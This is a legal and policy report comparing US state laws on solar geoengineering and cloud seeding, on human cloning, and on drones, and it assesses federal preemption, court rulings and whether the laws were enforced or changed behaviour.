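In February 2026 a group of conservative lawyers who oppose geoengineering launched a campaign called The GeoFight, and by August it was preparing to sue start-ups that want to reflect sunlight, according to *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026). The state bans give individuals no right to sue, and a plaintiff who claimed damages under ordinary injury law would face the same problem of proof that defeated farmers who sued cloud seeders.

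### What federal law adds

The federal government gives states little help in finding out who is modifying the weather above them. Operators must notify NOAA under the federal reporting act at least ten days before starting and file a final report within 45 days of finishing. The rules expressly cover releases meant to change how much sunlight reaches the earth, but NOAA cannot refuse a project.

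NOAA has also struggled to manage the reports it receives. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026), published in February, found that NOAA was failing to give the public complete and useful information. GAO estimated that 78 percent of initial reports, which operators file before they begin, contained at least one error. NOAA had no written guidance for the staff who checked them. The forms have hardly changed since 1974 and fit solar geoengineering badly, and NOAA officials told the auditors that they do not look for operators who fail to report, according to the Florida environmental news site The Invading Sea. GAO recommended written guidance, better instructions for the forms, and regular contact with operators and with state and local agencies. NOAA agreed. Until it makes those changes, a lack of federal reports for a state is very weak evidence that no weather modification took place there.

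No other federal agency is clearly responsible for regulating solar geoengineering. The EPA announced in July 2025 that it was reviewing its powers and demanded information from at least one start-up that had released sulfur dioxide, but as of July 2026 it had issued no rules on solar geoengineering. A bill in Congress to criminalize weather modification did not pass. The state bans are therefore fairly safe from preemption, because a company that files its federal report does not receive federal permission that a state could contradict. The main exception is aviation law, which would matter only if a state tried to regulate aircraft engines or flights.

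### Would permits work better than a ban?

Hester and Segall argue that a state loses oversight when it bans everything, because an agency that can only refuse cannot allow harmless experiments or require monitoring, disclosure and a published report from risky ones. They also object that bans cost money to enforce, threaten useful cloud seeding and discourage research that governments may need if warming becomes an emergency.

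Their alternative is a model bill, drafted for Texas, that would require a permit for any release above a set size into the stratosphere. Applicants would have to submit a risk assessment, proof of insurance and a monitoring plan. The state's environmental commission would give at least 60 days' notice, hold a hearing and keep a public register of applications. It could grant the permit only if the risks of the release were substantially smaller than the risks of refusing it. Operating without a permit could bring penalties of up to $50,000 a day, as well as criminal penalties.

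Florida's history weakens this argument, because permits provide information only when somebody applies. The state required licenses for 68 years and apparently never received an application, so its licensing system produced no more oversight than the ban has. The model bill would also leave outdoor releases below its size threshold to the flawed federal reporting system. Depending on where a state set that threshold, Make Sunsets could continue its small, unannounced releases, even though they are among the few real events behind the demand for regulation.

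Precaution is also a reasonable argument for bans. Scientists still disagree about the side effects of reflecting sunlight, and Hester and Segall themselves mention "termination shock", the rapid warming that could follow if a long-running program suddenly stopped. In a letter to NOAA about cloud brightening, the chairmen of the House Science Committee (2026) linked poor federal records to the risk that someone might act unilaterally, though they asked for closer scrutiny, not a ban. A state with no cloud seeders and no planned experiments gives up little by banning both. It also doesn't have to copy Florida's expensive system. Tennessee's ban is a single sentence, with no hotline or airport reports, so much of the waste that critics describe comes from how Florida chose to enforce its ban.

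Bans have the fewest drawbacks in states where there is little activity to prevent, which weakens the precautionary argument for them. A ban in Tennessee wouldn't protect the state from particles that somebody releases into the stratosphere elsewhere, since winds would carry them across state borders. In a state where people want to seed clouds or run experiments, a ban would stop some unaccountable projects, but also the useful ones.

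On August 22 and 23, 2026, the company Rainmaker flew seven cloud-seeding missions with drones over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) estimates that the flights produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of extra precipitation, enough to cover that many acres a foot deep. Residents and local officials had not expected the flights, and many were angry. On October 20, the Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has almost 60,000 people, responded by requiring permits for weather modification. Applicants must describe the chemicals and flares they will use, and how often and how long they will fly (O'Hara, *Kenai Peninsula Borough Assembly enacts weather modification permit process*, 2026). Anyone who goes ahead without a permit faces a fine.

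Segall, who helped write the Texas model bill, praised the borough in the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) and called its law the first of its kind in the world. States had been licensing cloud seeders since the 1950s, including Florida until 2025, but the borough's law may be the first to name climate interventions alongside weather modification. The borough also passed a resolution urging Alaska's legislature to either prohibit unauthorized projects or regulate them through permits.

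## What did state bans on human cloning forbid, and did they matter?

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Within weeks, members of Congress and state legislators introduced bills to ban cloning people. *1997 California Legislative Service 688 (West)* (Abel, 1998) lists proposals in 14 states in 1997 and 21 in early 1998. By 2015, 17 states had bans, according to The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state cloning laws. No one has ever shown that a cloned child exists.

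Most of the argument over these laws was about medical research. The technique that might produce a cloned child can also produce stem cells for research, and that use bitterly divided legislators who agreed about cloning children.

### One technique with two uses

Dolly's makers used cell nuclear transfer, which works like this:

1. A scientist removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an egg.
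2. The scientist replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, from the animal or person to be copied.
3. An electrical or chemical stimulus makes the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilized it. In humans, the embryo becomes a hollow ball of cells, called a blastocyst, after about five days.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor then transfers the embryo to a uterus to try to produce a baby. In research cloning, a scientist removes stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. These cells can grow into many kinds of tissue. They carry the DNA of the person who gave the skin cell, so that person's immune system might accept a transplant grown from the cells.

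Hardly anyone in authority defended reproductive cloning. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 nuclear transfers, and a National Academy of Sciences panel called the cloning of babies "dangerous and likely to fail" (HealthDay, *Scientists Urge U.S. to Ban Human Cloning*, 2002). Research cloning divided people as other research that destroys embryos did. Opponents held that an embryo has the moral status of a person, while supporters gave more weight to the patients the research might help.

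### California's five-year moratorium

California was the first state to ban human cloning. The act, which Governor Pete Wilson signed on October 4, 1997, followed the main recommendations of President Clinton's bioethics commission. It banned the cloning of "an entire human being" until January 1, 2003. Research cloning stayed legal because the act defined cloning as nuclear transfer done to start a pregnancy.

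The act did not create a crime. The state's health director could fine an organization up to $1 million and an individual up to $250,000, or twice what they had earned from the cloning if that was more. A business that broke the law would also lose its license, and a doctor could face professional discipline. Abel thought the loss of a license might deter a company more than the fine, which the director could choose not to impose.

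The legislature also ordered a study by an expert committee, due by the end of 2001, a year before the ban expired. The state took until December 1998 to appoint the twelve members, who worked without pay and came from fields including law, medicine, biotechnology and religion. One of them, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, described their work to the US Senate in *Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely* (2002). The members began with very different views on both kinds of cloning and argued until the day before they delivered the report on January 11, 2002, but they agreed unanimously on all five of its recommendations.

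*Cloning Californians?* (Quintero, 2002) summarizes the committee's recommendations. The committee wanted a ban on reproductive cloning with no expiry date, so that anyone who wished to allow it would have to persuade a later legislature. It wanted research cloning to remain legal if scientists stopped at about 14 days of development, obtained consent from the people who gave cells, and had an ethics board approve the work. It also advised the state to watch what Congress and other states did, let an agency refine the legal definition of cloning as the science changed, and set up a permanent source of expert advice.

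The members agreed more about these conclusions than about the reasons for them. All of them thought the danger to the child justified a ban. A large majority would have kept the ban even if cloning became safe, but they could not agree on which other objection was decisive.

Governor Gray Davis signed two laws on September 22, 2002. One made the ban on reproductive cloning permanent. The other, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 253* (2002), permitted research on stem cells from any source, including nuclear transfer, subject to ethics review and the embryo donor's consent. The new ban used the committee's definition almost word for word, let the health department refine it, and also covered nonhuman eggs. Scientists in Wisconsin had shown in 1998 that a cow's egg could accept the DNA of other mammals, and Abel had warned that the 1997 act mentioned only human eggs.

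California's method worked well. The legislature at first banned only the use that almost everyone opposed, and it had to vote again by a fixed date, with better information. The study then improved the text of the law. Maryland's legislators had also wanted time for a review when they banned cloud seeding in 1965, but their next ban set out no findings. Louisiana copied California's sunset clause in 1999, but its legislature let the ban expire in 2003.

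The method had limits too. The state took more than a year to appoint anyone. The legislature also did not share the committee's consensus. The permanent ban passed the state senate 22–5, nearly along party lines, according to California Healthline's *Senate Approves Bills to ‘Make Permanent’ Ban on Reproductive Cloning*. Republican opponents objected that it left research cloning legal. The stem-cell bill won a single Republican vote, Defrancesco reported in *California endorses stem cell research*. Above all, the state could pause cloning for five years and wait for its experts without taking anything away from anyone, because nobody in California was close to cloning a child. A pause on a technology that people already use would be much more disruptive.

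### Which step does the law forbid?

Some state bans forbid both kinds of cloning, and others forbid only reproductive cloning. The reproductive-only bans differ in when the offense occurs. California's law depends on the purpose for which someone makes the embryo, while Missouri's depends on implantation.

Take a diabetes researcher who puts the nucleus of a patient's skin cell into a donated human egg, grows the embryo for five days and removes its stem cells. Nobody plans a pregnancy. In Michigan, the researcher has committed a felony and faces up to ten years in prison, because the state defines cloning as the use of nuclear transfer "to produce a human embryo". In California, the same experiment is legal if an ethics board has approved it. It is also legal in Missouri, provided that nobody bought the egg. A fertility doctor who makes an identical embryo for a couple who want a cloned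 child is in a different position:

| What the laboratory does | Michigan | California | Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a cloned embryo and takes stem cells from it | Felony | Legal, with ethics review | Legal |
| Makes a cloned embryo for a pregnancy, but has not transferred it | Felony | Illegal, with civil penalties | Unclear, unless a court calls it an attempt to implant |
| Makes a cloned embryo and transfers it to a uterus | Felony | Illegal, with civil penalties | Illegal |

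Michigan's act has an exception for scientific research and cell-based therapies, but surveys of state law, including one by the Guttmacher Institute, still class it as a ban on creating cloned embryos for any purpose. The act may not cover a doctor who implants a cloned embryo made in another state, because that doctor would not have used nuclear transfer in Michigan. Oklahoma covers that case by also banning people from importing or receiving anything produced by human cloning.

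Missouri's definition caused the fiercest dispute. In 2006, voters considered an amendment to the state constitution that would protect stem-cell research and provide that nobody may "clone or attempt to clone a human being". The text, in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2006 Ballot Measure* (2006), defined cloning as implanting in a uterus anything other than a fertilized egg in order to start a pregnancy. Opponents challenged this definition in the Missouri Court of Appeals case *Missourians Against Human Cloning, et al., Appellants v. Robin Carnahan*, arguing that cloning happens earlier, in the laboratory. The measure reached the ballot and passed.

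The opponents of Missouri's 2006 amendment were right that, in ordinary scientific usage, an embryo made by nuclear transfer is already a clone. A voter who read only the headline promise could have thought the amendment banned more than it did. But the amendment defined its terms, and its supporters could reply that few people think of a five-day-old embryo in a dish when they hear "human being". An entry in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2008 Initiative Petitions* (2008) shows that opponents tried to add their own definition two years later, but the 2006 wording was still in the constitution in 2015.

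Other states wrote definitions that might not work at all. Greely had complained that several early bills banned the "replication of a human individual by cultivating a cell with genetic material" through birth, which seems to cover ordinary reproduction too. New Jersey enacted that phrase in 2004. *Legislators as Lobbyists* (Andrews, 2004) points out that a clone is usually not quite "genetically identical" to the person copied, because the donated egg contributes a little DNA from outside its nucleus. Montana's 2009 ban nevertheless uses those words. Massachusetts prohibits reproductive cloning without defining it.

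The New Atlantis gives the fullest count, for the summer of 2015. The journal opposes research cloning and calls laws that permit it "clone-and-kill" laws, but it quotes the statutes, so readers can check how it classifies them:

| Type of law | States |
|---|---|
| Bans both kinds of cloning (7) | Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Virginia |
| Bans reproductive cloning only (10) | California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey, Rhode Island |
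| May ban research cloning only (1) | Minnesota, under a 1973 law on embryo experiments |

Several of these entries are debatable. Virginia forbids the creation of a "human being" by nuclear transfer, and some surveys classify that as a ban on reproductive cloning only. The table omits Indiana because its law is aimed mainly at hospitals and state institutions, but other lists count it as a full ban. Rhode Island's first two bans had sunset clauses, and the state had no ban between 2010 and 2013. Its third was due to expire in 2017, so the second group has only nine states unless the legislature renewed it.

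### Seed, Clonaid and the missing prosecutions

Two announcements did more than any laboratory result to keep legislators interested in cloning. The first came in January 1998, when Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said he was ready to open a human cloning clinic. President Clinton asked Congress for a ban in his weekly radio address, and state legislators introduced a second wave of bills. Michigan and Rhode Island enacted bans that year. Seed is not known to have cloned anyone, and his home state of Illinois did not pass a cloning law until 2008.

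In December 2002, Clonaid, a company tied to a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned baby but never proved the claim. State legislators reacted at once, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bills to Ban Human Cloning Multiply in States* (2003) counted 47 bills in 21 states by mid-March. One sponsor, Indiana state senator Patricia Miller, said states were acting because the federal government had not. Her bill would have made cloning a felony with up to four years in prison.

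Andrews found 133 bills on cloning and stem cells in 38 states in 2002 and 2003, and suspected that some sponsors cared more about political posturing than about passing a law. The preamble to a Virginia resolution on embryo research mentioned the state's history of slavery. A Kentucky bill listed diseases that research cloning might cure, although it only required scientists to register and pay $50. A Florida bill would have made anyone who took part in reproductive cloning pay to support the child until adulthood.

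No prosecution under a state cloning law has come to light. The laws may have deterred cloning, since the penalties were severe (Louisiana's included a $10 million fine for an organization), but a comparison between states gives little sign that they did. In 2015, 33 states, including Texas, Florida and New York, had no direct ban on reproductive cloning, and no cloned child appeared there either. Seed also failed to produce a clone in a state without a ban.

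Biology explains the absence of human clones better than the bans do. When Greely testified in 2002, cloned mammals had birth defects at ten times the normal rate, many pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth, and attempts to clone monkeys and apes had almost entirely failed. He thought statutory bans were useful but perhaps not essential, because professional condemnation, the risk of lawsuits and doctors' own ethics should already have stopped "all but the most reckless physicians". These pressures existed in every state, so comparing states with and without bans cannot rule out that a ban deterred a few people who would have ignored them.

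The bans may deter more attempts in future. In 2018, scientists in China announced that they had cloned two monkeys with a version of the technique used to clone Dolly. Cloning a person remains dangerous, but the monkeys removed one of the strongest reasons for thinking it impossible.

### Why Congress never passed a ban

Congress came close to a national ban in 2001. On July 31, the House voted 265–162 to prohibit both reproductive and research cloning, as well as the import of any product derived from a cloned embryo (Congressional Research Service, 2002). President George W. Bush endorsed the companion bill in the Senate, while 40 Nobel laureates supported research cloning. A rival Senate bill, which Greely supported, would have punished reproductive cloning with up to ten years in prison and allowed research cloning under federal ethics rules. Neither bill became law. In 2003, bipartisan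 sponsors introduced another bill to ban reproductive cloning and allow research cloning (Agres, 2003, *And in this corner*). It also failed.

Members of both parties agreed that nobody should clone a child, but neither side would enact a ban on reproductive cloning alone. People who believed that embryos were persons objected that such a ban would let scientists create cloned embryos while forbidding the only act that could let one live. Supporters of research would not give up possible treatments to obtain a ban on something that no competent doctor was trying. The president's bioethics council unanimously favored a ban on reproductive cloning in July 2002, but supported a four-year moratorium on research cloning by only 10 votes to 7 (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

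Some opponents of research cloning also made the practical argument that cloned embryos in laboratories would sooner or later end up in someone's uterus. Greely called this "largely silly", because it would take a rogue doctor who could not make a cloned embryo but could obtain one from a research laboratory, and judging by other mammals, making the embryo is the easy part. He did accept the argument as a reason to keep records of such embryos and have ethics boards supervise the work.

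Scientists had their own reasons to fear a badly drafted law. A 1997 Florida bill would have made any cloning of human DNA a felony, although laboratories copy DNA every day to make medicines and police use the same methods to identify suspects. Its sponsors withdrew it. In February 1998, a US Senate bill to ban nuclear transfer with human cells failed 42 to 54, partly because of similar worries about research.

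After Seed's announcement, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to fill the gap by claiming that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, just as a company does before it tests a new drug on patients. This gave the agency a way to stop a clinic in any state, but the claim's legal basis was weak. A Boston Herald editorial quoted by Abel objected that cloning need not involve a new drug, and Greely called the claim questionable. No court has ruled on it. Federal law otherwise restricts only the funding of cloning research and related matters, as The New Atlantis' *Part Four* explains.

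There was no federal statute on cloning, so the state bans faced little risk of preemption. They faced a greater risk of being struck down as unconstitutional. In 1990, a federal court struck down an Illinois ban on embryo and fetal research because the law did not define "experimentation", so scientists could not tell what was illegal. The vaguest cloning bans have the same weakness. Nobody seems to have challenged one on that ground, perhaps because few people have wanted to do what the bans forbid.

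### Did the broad bans hold back research?

The bans in the first group covered research cloning, which scientists can actually do. Several laboratories around the world now make human stem cells by nuclear transfer, according to the review *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*. Researchers in Oregon, which had no cloning law, were the first to succeed, in 2013. The same experiment would have been a felony in Michigan.

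One success in a state without a ban does not prove that bans drove scientists away, but some states thought the law affected where research happened. Supporters of California's 2002 stem-cell law expected it to attract researchers and companies. Two years later, voters there added protection for research cloning to the state constitution and created an institute to fund stem-cell research. Iowa, which had banned both kinds of cloning, replaced that law in 2007 with one that allows the creation of cloned embryos for stem cells.

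The effect of the bans is hard to separate from the effect of funding. A scientist who moved to California may have gone for the grants. The federal government would not fund research that destroyed embryos, so a state with its own fund had an advantage whatever its cloning law allowed. Older restrictions on embryo research also overlapped with the bans. Louisiana's ban on reproductive cloning did not cover cloning for research, but a separate state law forbade growing embryos from fertility treatment for research, so scientists there had good reason to avoid the whole field. *Can We Do That Here?* (Matthews and Moralí) counts 29 states with laws that affect research on human embryos, 11 of which ban it.

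The supply of eggs may have mattered as much as either. Nuclear transfer uses up many eggs, and donating them is unpleasant and carries some risk. A state could therefore allow research cloning but still make it very difficult by forbidding researchers to pay for eggs, as California and Missouri do. New York has no cloning ban, and in 2009 its stem-cell board agreed to fund work with eggs that researchers had bought.

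### Embryos the statutes did not foresee

Scientists can now grow stem cells into structures that behave like an early embryo for several days, without using an egg, sperm or nuclear transfer. McKay (2026) writes in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no American law settles when such a structure becomes an embryo. Michigan's ban probably does not cover these structures, because it depends on nuclear transfer. Arizona's might, because it forbids attempts to create a human embryo in the laboratory by any means other than fertilization.

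A second test may come from California. In 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the founder of R3 Bio, a start-up in Richmond, had pitched "brainless clones" as spare bodies for people who need organs. Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones* reports that the company categorically denies this. California's ban would probably apply to any attempt to make such clones there, because it covers the creation of a fetus substantially identical to someone already born. Missouri's ban would apply only if the embryo entered a uterus, so a company that managed to use an artificial womb could argue that it had broken no cloning law there. Iowa's definition is similar but also covers a "substitute for a woman's uterus".

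## Which state drone laws survived federal aviation law, and were they used?

Congress largely left cloud seeding to the states and never banned human cloning, so state laws on those subjects met little federal resistance. Drones are a harder test of state power because a federal agency already controlled the airspace when states began to regulate drones in 2013. Federal law gives the national government "exclusive sovereignty" over US airspace, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft to keep its use safe and efficient. In 2012 Congress told the agency to plan how civilian drones could safely join other air traffic. A state that restricted drones risked obstructing that plan, even if it had good local reasons.

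### What legislators feared

In 2013 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, counted drone bills in 43 states and new laws in nine. DroneLife (2014) reported that 35 states debated drone rules in 2014 and 11 enacted or changed them. According to the FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023), at least 44 states had passed drone laws by July 2023.

At first, legislators worried mainly about police use of drones. Almost all the bills on the ACLU's 2013 list would have required officers to get a warrant, based on probable cause, before using a drone in an investigation. In a law review note, Bentley argues that the Fourth Amendment probably lets police watch someone by drone without a warrant, as long as the drone does not physically trespass and records only what is visible from public airspace. If so, legislators who wanted a stricter rule had to enact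 one.

Brendan Schulman, a lawyer who specialized in drones, told The Washington Times (2014) that police needed a warrant under these laws even if they flew the drone where they could have flown a helicopter. The laws restricted the use of drones rather than a kind of spying. There is a case for that distinction, because helicopters are too expensive for police to send one after everybody.

Legislators also worried about private operators, and at least 15 states passed privacy rules aimed at people who use drones to spy on others. Some states banned flights over refineries, power plants and prisons, as smugglers were dropping drugs, phones and weapons into prison yards. Those bans came closest to the FAA's work because they controlled where an aircraft could fly.

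### Why four of Newton's rules fell

*Singer v. City of Newton* (2017) was the first detailed ruling on where federal aviation law leaves room for local drone rules. In December 2016 the city council of Newton, Massachusetts, passed a drone ordinance, mainly to protect residents' privacy. Offenders got one warning and then a $50 fine. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, challenged four of the ordinance's provisions, and a federal district court struck down all four. Preemption works the same way for state laws, so the ruling also mattered to state legislatures.

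Singer argued that federal law occupied the whole field of drone regulation. The court disagreed because the FAA itself had written that state or local law might be the best way to handle some issues, such as privacy. It then compared each challenged provision with the federal rules:

1. **Registration.** Owners had to register every drone with the city clerk. The FAA had announced that nobody could add a registration requirement for drones in navigable airspace without its approval, and Newton had not asked for approval. The city pointed out that Congress had barred the FAA from registering hobbyists' drones, which seemed to leave a gap for cities to fill. The court replied that Newton's rule covered all drones, at any altitude.
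2. **Flights over private land.** A pilot needed the owner's permission to fly below 400 feet. The FAA already required drones to stay below roughly that height, so a pilot without permission had almost nowhere left to fly.
3. **Flights over public land.** A pilot needed the city's permission at any altitude. Together with the rule on private land, this amounted to a ban on drones throughout Newton unless somebody on the ground consented. The court held that such a ban would defeat Congress's plan to bring drones into the national airspace.
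4. **Line of sight.** The ordinance required operators to keep their drones in view. As the court read the federal rule, a designated observer could watch the drone instead, and the FAA could waive the requirement altogether. Newton had therefore tightened a federal safety rule.

The court reasoned more broadly about the line-of-sight rule than about the other provisions. It treated aviation safety as an exclusively federal subject and relied on an earlier decision against a Rhode Island law that required drug tests for airline pilots. On this reasoning, federal law left room for some state and local drone regulation, but not for rules on flight safety, even for drones.

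Singer had not challenged the ordinance's ban on using drones for surveillance or to invade places where people reasonably expect privacy. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2017) noted that the court let the ban stand for this reason. The court did not approve the ban, but Newton kept the provision that most directly served the ordinance's purpose, and the judge said the city could redraft the rest.

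### Why the Texas flight bans survived

Texas passed its main drone law, Chapter 423 of the state's Government Code, in 2013. Its surveillance provisions make it a crime to photograph a person or private property from a drone "with the intent to conduct surveillance". The provisions have at least 21 exemptions, but none for journalists. The exemptions include police, the military, academic work, pictures taken with consent, pictures of public property and most pictures taken from below eight feet in a public place.

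The no-fly provisions ban flights below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as airports and refineries. Commercial operators who followed the FAA's rules were exempt, although the state seems to have removed that exemption for prisons in 2023.

Two press associations and a freelance journalist sued, arguing that the surveillance provisions violated the First Amendment and that the no-fly provisions were both unconstitutional and preempted. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, Judge Willett (2024) rejected the preemption claim entirely, writing for a unanimous panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The opinion replaced one from 2023.

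Willett began with the presumption that federal law does not preempt the states' police powers. The FAA had considered adding a preemption clause to its 2016 drone rule but declined, partly because state law might protect privacy better. Its 2023 fact sheet listed low-altitude limits over certain infrastructure among the restrictions more likely to be valid. Willett concluded that, under federal law, states are expected to regulate drones alongside the FAA, so the Texas law could not be an obstacle to any federal purpose.

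The Texas result is easier to reconcile with Newton's defeat than Willett's reasoning is. Newton restricted flights over every property in the city, while Texas restricted them only over selected sites and exempted many commercial pilots. But Willett wrote that the FAA had "never pursued" uniform or exclusive drone regulation. Six months earlier, the FAA had issued a fact sheet claiming exclusive authority over drone safety and the efficient use of airspace "at any altitude" and rejecting the idea that states could "co-regulate" those two subjects.

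Willett also reads the infrastructure example generously. The FAA favored low-altitude limits that let drones pass overhead, but it generally keeps drones below 400 feet, so the Texas ban leaves hobbyists very little room to fly over a refinery. The exemption for commercial pilots supports the law better than the altitude limit does.

### The line between operation and use

The FAA first gave states guidance on drone laws in December 2015. sUAS News' *FAA Issues Fact Sheet on State and Local UAS Laws* (2015) reported that the agency recommended that states consult it before restricting altitudes or flight paths, or requiring drones to carry particular equipment. Under the guidance, states could generally regulate privacy, trespass, zoning and police operations.

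Some people took the word "consultation" to mean that a state could regulate flight safety if it talked to the FAA first. The 2023 fact sheet corrected them. A state may not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace at all, even by copying a federal rule and enforcing it locally. Aviation lawyers at the firm Fox Rothschild concluded in *UAS & Federal Preemption* that states could regulate only a small part of drone operations. The agency's examples give a more detailed picture:

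| Subject | Probably preempted | Probably valid |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A ban on drones over a whole city | A law against voyeurism, or low-altitude limits over schools and parks |
| Security | A flight ban over a broad range of facilities | Narrow, low-altitude limits over certain critical infrastructure |
| Pilots | A state license or safety training | Rules on where a pilot may stand |
| Routes | Drone "highways" | Rules on where drones take off and land |
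| Equipment | Required software that keeps drones out of set areas | None listed |
| Registration | A scheme that regulates safety | A purely administrative record |
| Police | None listed | A warrant requirement for surveillance |

The fact sheet is the FAA's legal opinion, and a court can disagree with it. The FAA has also changed its position on details. Newton lost on registration partly because the FAA claimed at the time that only it could register drones, but by 2023 the agency accepted some administrative registration by states.

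The FAA's rule of thumb is that a state law is more likely to survive preemption if it restricts "how UAS are utilized (i.e., conduct)" than if it restricts where drones may fly. *Singer* and *McCraw* mostly fit this distinction between operation and use. Courts are likely to strike down a state rule on how to fly a drone safely, such as a line-of-sight rule, and to uphold a rule against using one to spy on a neighbor or smuggle a phone into prison.

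Flight bans are the difficult cases because they restrict drone operation to prevent misuse. A law's purpose helps it survive, as when the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because its purpose was economic. But a privacy purpose did not save Newton's rules in *Singer*, because they left pilots almost nowhere to fly. Many of these cases depend on how much flying the law prevents. Texas could ban flights over a prison, but under the reasoning in *Singer* it could not ban them over all of Dallas.

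Whether federal law preempts a drone restriction can also depend on who operates the drone. Another federal statute preempts state laws that relate to the prices, routes or services of airlines, and the FAA applies it to drone companies with federal authority to carry goods between states. A local flight restriction might therefore bind a hobbyist but not a delivery company flying the same route.

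### What Texas achieved without arrests

Almost nobody enforced Chapter 423. In about a decade, the state police issued six warnings and one citation to drone operators, none under that law. Neither the Department of Public Safety nor its Highway Patrol ever arrested anyone under it.

The Hays County district attorney's office brought one case. According to its lawyer, the defendant had secretly photographed a neighbor, which the surveillance provisions were meant to stop. The case ended in a deferred disposition, which usually lets a defendant avoid a conviction by meeting certain conditions.

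The law still changed what journalists did. Joseph Pappalardo, the freelancer who sued, stopped taking drone pictures in Texas after a boss told him in 2017 that the company would not pay for his defense. He missed the chance to photograph the damage from Hurricane Harvey. The Dallas Morning News banned its photographers from using drones. Brandon Wade, another freelancer, estimated that the law cost him thousands of dollars in lost work.

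The best evidence of deterrence comes from the aftermath of a 2022 district court ruling for the journalists, which barred the defendants from enforcing Chapter 423. The Dallas Morning News then dropped its ban, and Pappalardo and another photographer began flying for news work. These facts come from the plaintiffs, who had an interest in showing that the law had hurt them. But the change closely followed the injunction, and they had an obvious reason not to fly before it. There is no comparable evidence for the bans on cloning or solar geoengineering, because there was hardly any activity for those laws to stop.

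But the law did not deter everyone equally. In July 2018, police in San Marcos told the photographer Guillermo Calzada that he had broken state law by filming an apartment fire with a drone. They did not cite him, and he kept flying when no officers were around. Newspapers had lawyers, as well as reputations to protect, so they obeyed more carefully than he did. Someone who wants to spy on a neighbor has less reason to be careful, and nobody knows how many such people the law has deterred.

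A person photographed in violation of Chapter 423 can also sue the operator, so an editor had reason to worry even though the police were inactive.

#### How non-enforcement shaped the lawsuit

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a real or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The journalists' claims depended on what counted as an injury:

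- They argued that Chapter 423 was so vague that it denied them due process. None of them had faced arrest or prosecution, and the court saw no credible threat of either, so it dismissed this claim for lack of standing.
- They argued that the law restricted speech. Courts relax the standing rules in free-speech cases because a person who keeps quiet out of fear has already lost something. The canceled drone work was therefore enough, even without an arrest.
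- They argued that federal law preempted the no-fly provisions. Wade's lost income gave them standing here.

The lack of enforcement also led the court to dismiss the free-speech claims against the heads of the two state police agencies. A state official is generally immune from a federal lawsuit unless he has shown some willingness to enforce the law in question, and neither agency head had ever enforced Chapter 423. The Hays County district attorney remained a defendant because this immunity does not cover county officials. The journalists also could not block the provision that allows private suits, because none of the officials they had sued enforced it.

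A state that leaves a law unused can thus become harder to sue, even though the law may still deter cautious people. That is uncomfortable, but the doctrine sensibly keeps judges from spending their time on laws that threaten nobody.

The journalists lost their remaining claims on the merits. Willett held that flying a drone over a refinery is not speech. Taking pictures can be speech, he reasoned, but Texas had a substantial interest in privacy and had restricted only how people took them. The same picture would be legal if taken from a helicopter or a tall ladder.

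Other courts might have been less receptive to that argument. The district judge had held that both sets of provisions violated the First Amendment. The Fourth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits have strongly protected recording in cases about undercover filming, eavesdropping and secretly taped conversations, though a judge dissented in each. Willett also left open a challenge by a journalist who is actually prosecuted. The Texas law is therefore safe for now from a general challenge in the Fifth Circuit, but a similar law elsewhere may not be.

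Prosecutors can enforce rules on how drones are used when there is a victim and they can identify the pilot. In Rockingham County, Virginia, a woman's complaint about a drone stalking her eventually led to a conviction (Police1, *What happens when a drone stalks you?*, 2025).

### Did police follow the warrant laws?

Bentley estimates that about a third of the states require police to get a warrant before they use a drone for a search or surveillance. These laws carry little risk of preemption because they limit what police do with a drone without changing the FAA's flight rules. Alaska's 2014 law is a typical compromise. It requires a warrant but recognizes the usual legal exceptions and allows flights that are not part of a criminal investigation. It also requires police to train their pilots and log every flight.

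Exceptions to a warrant requirement can matter more than the requirement itself. Minnesota requires a warrant by default but exempts emergencies, training and other listed purposes. According to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Data and reports information for law enforcement*, the state's 2020 law requires each agency to report how often it flew without a warrant, the date and authorized purpose of each flight, and the annual cost of its program.

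In 2020, 93 agencies reported 1,171 drone flights without a warrant, according to Government Fleet's coverage of the state's first report. The trade site DroneXL (2026) lists 3,076 such flights for 2022, 6,603 for 2024 and 9,080 for 2025, when 135 agencies reported. The average rose from about 13 flights per agency in 2020 to 67 in 2025, so most of the growth came from agencies flying more often. In 2025, Rochester police flew 1,009 times without a warrant and the State Patrol flew 633 times, KROC News (2026) reported.

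The reports show that the warrant rule has not kept drones out of routine police work in Minnesota. They also give the public a count that it would not otherwise have, and they require only an annual form. They do not prove that police broke the law, since a flight to find a lost child or photograph a car crash may need no warrant. They are also weak evidence that police complied, because the police choose which exception to record and outsiders cannot check that choice from a list of dates and purposes.

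Illinois moved toward a similar arrangement. Its 2014 Freedom from Drone Surveillance Act bars police from gathering information with drones except for listed purposes. In June 2023 the state loosened some of these restrictions, as American Police Beat's *New Illinois legislation expands law enforcement use of drones* (2023) explains. But from June 16 of that year, agencies also had to report the details of individual flights, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *State Fiscal Year 2024 Illinois Freedom from Drone Surveillance Act Report* (2024).

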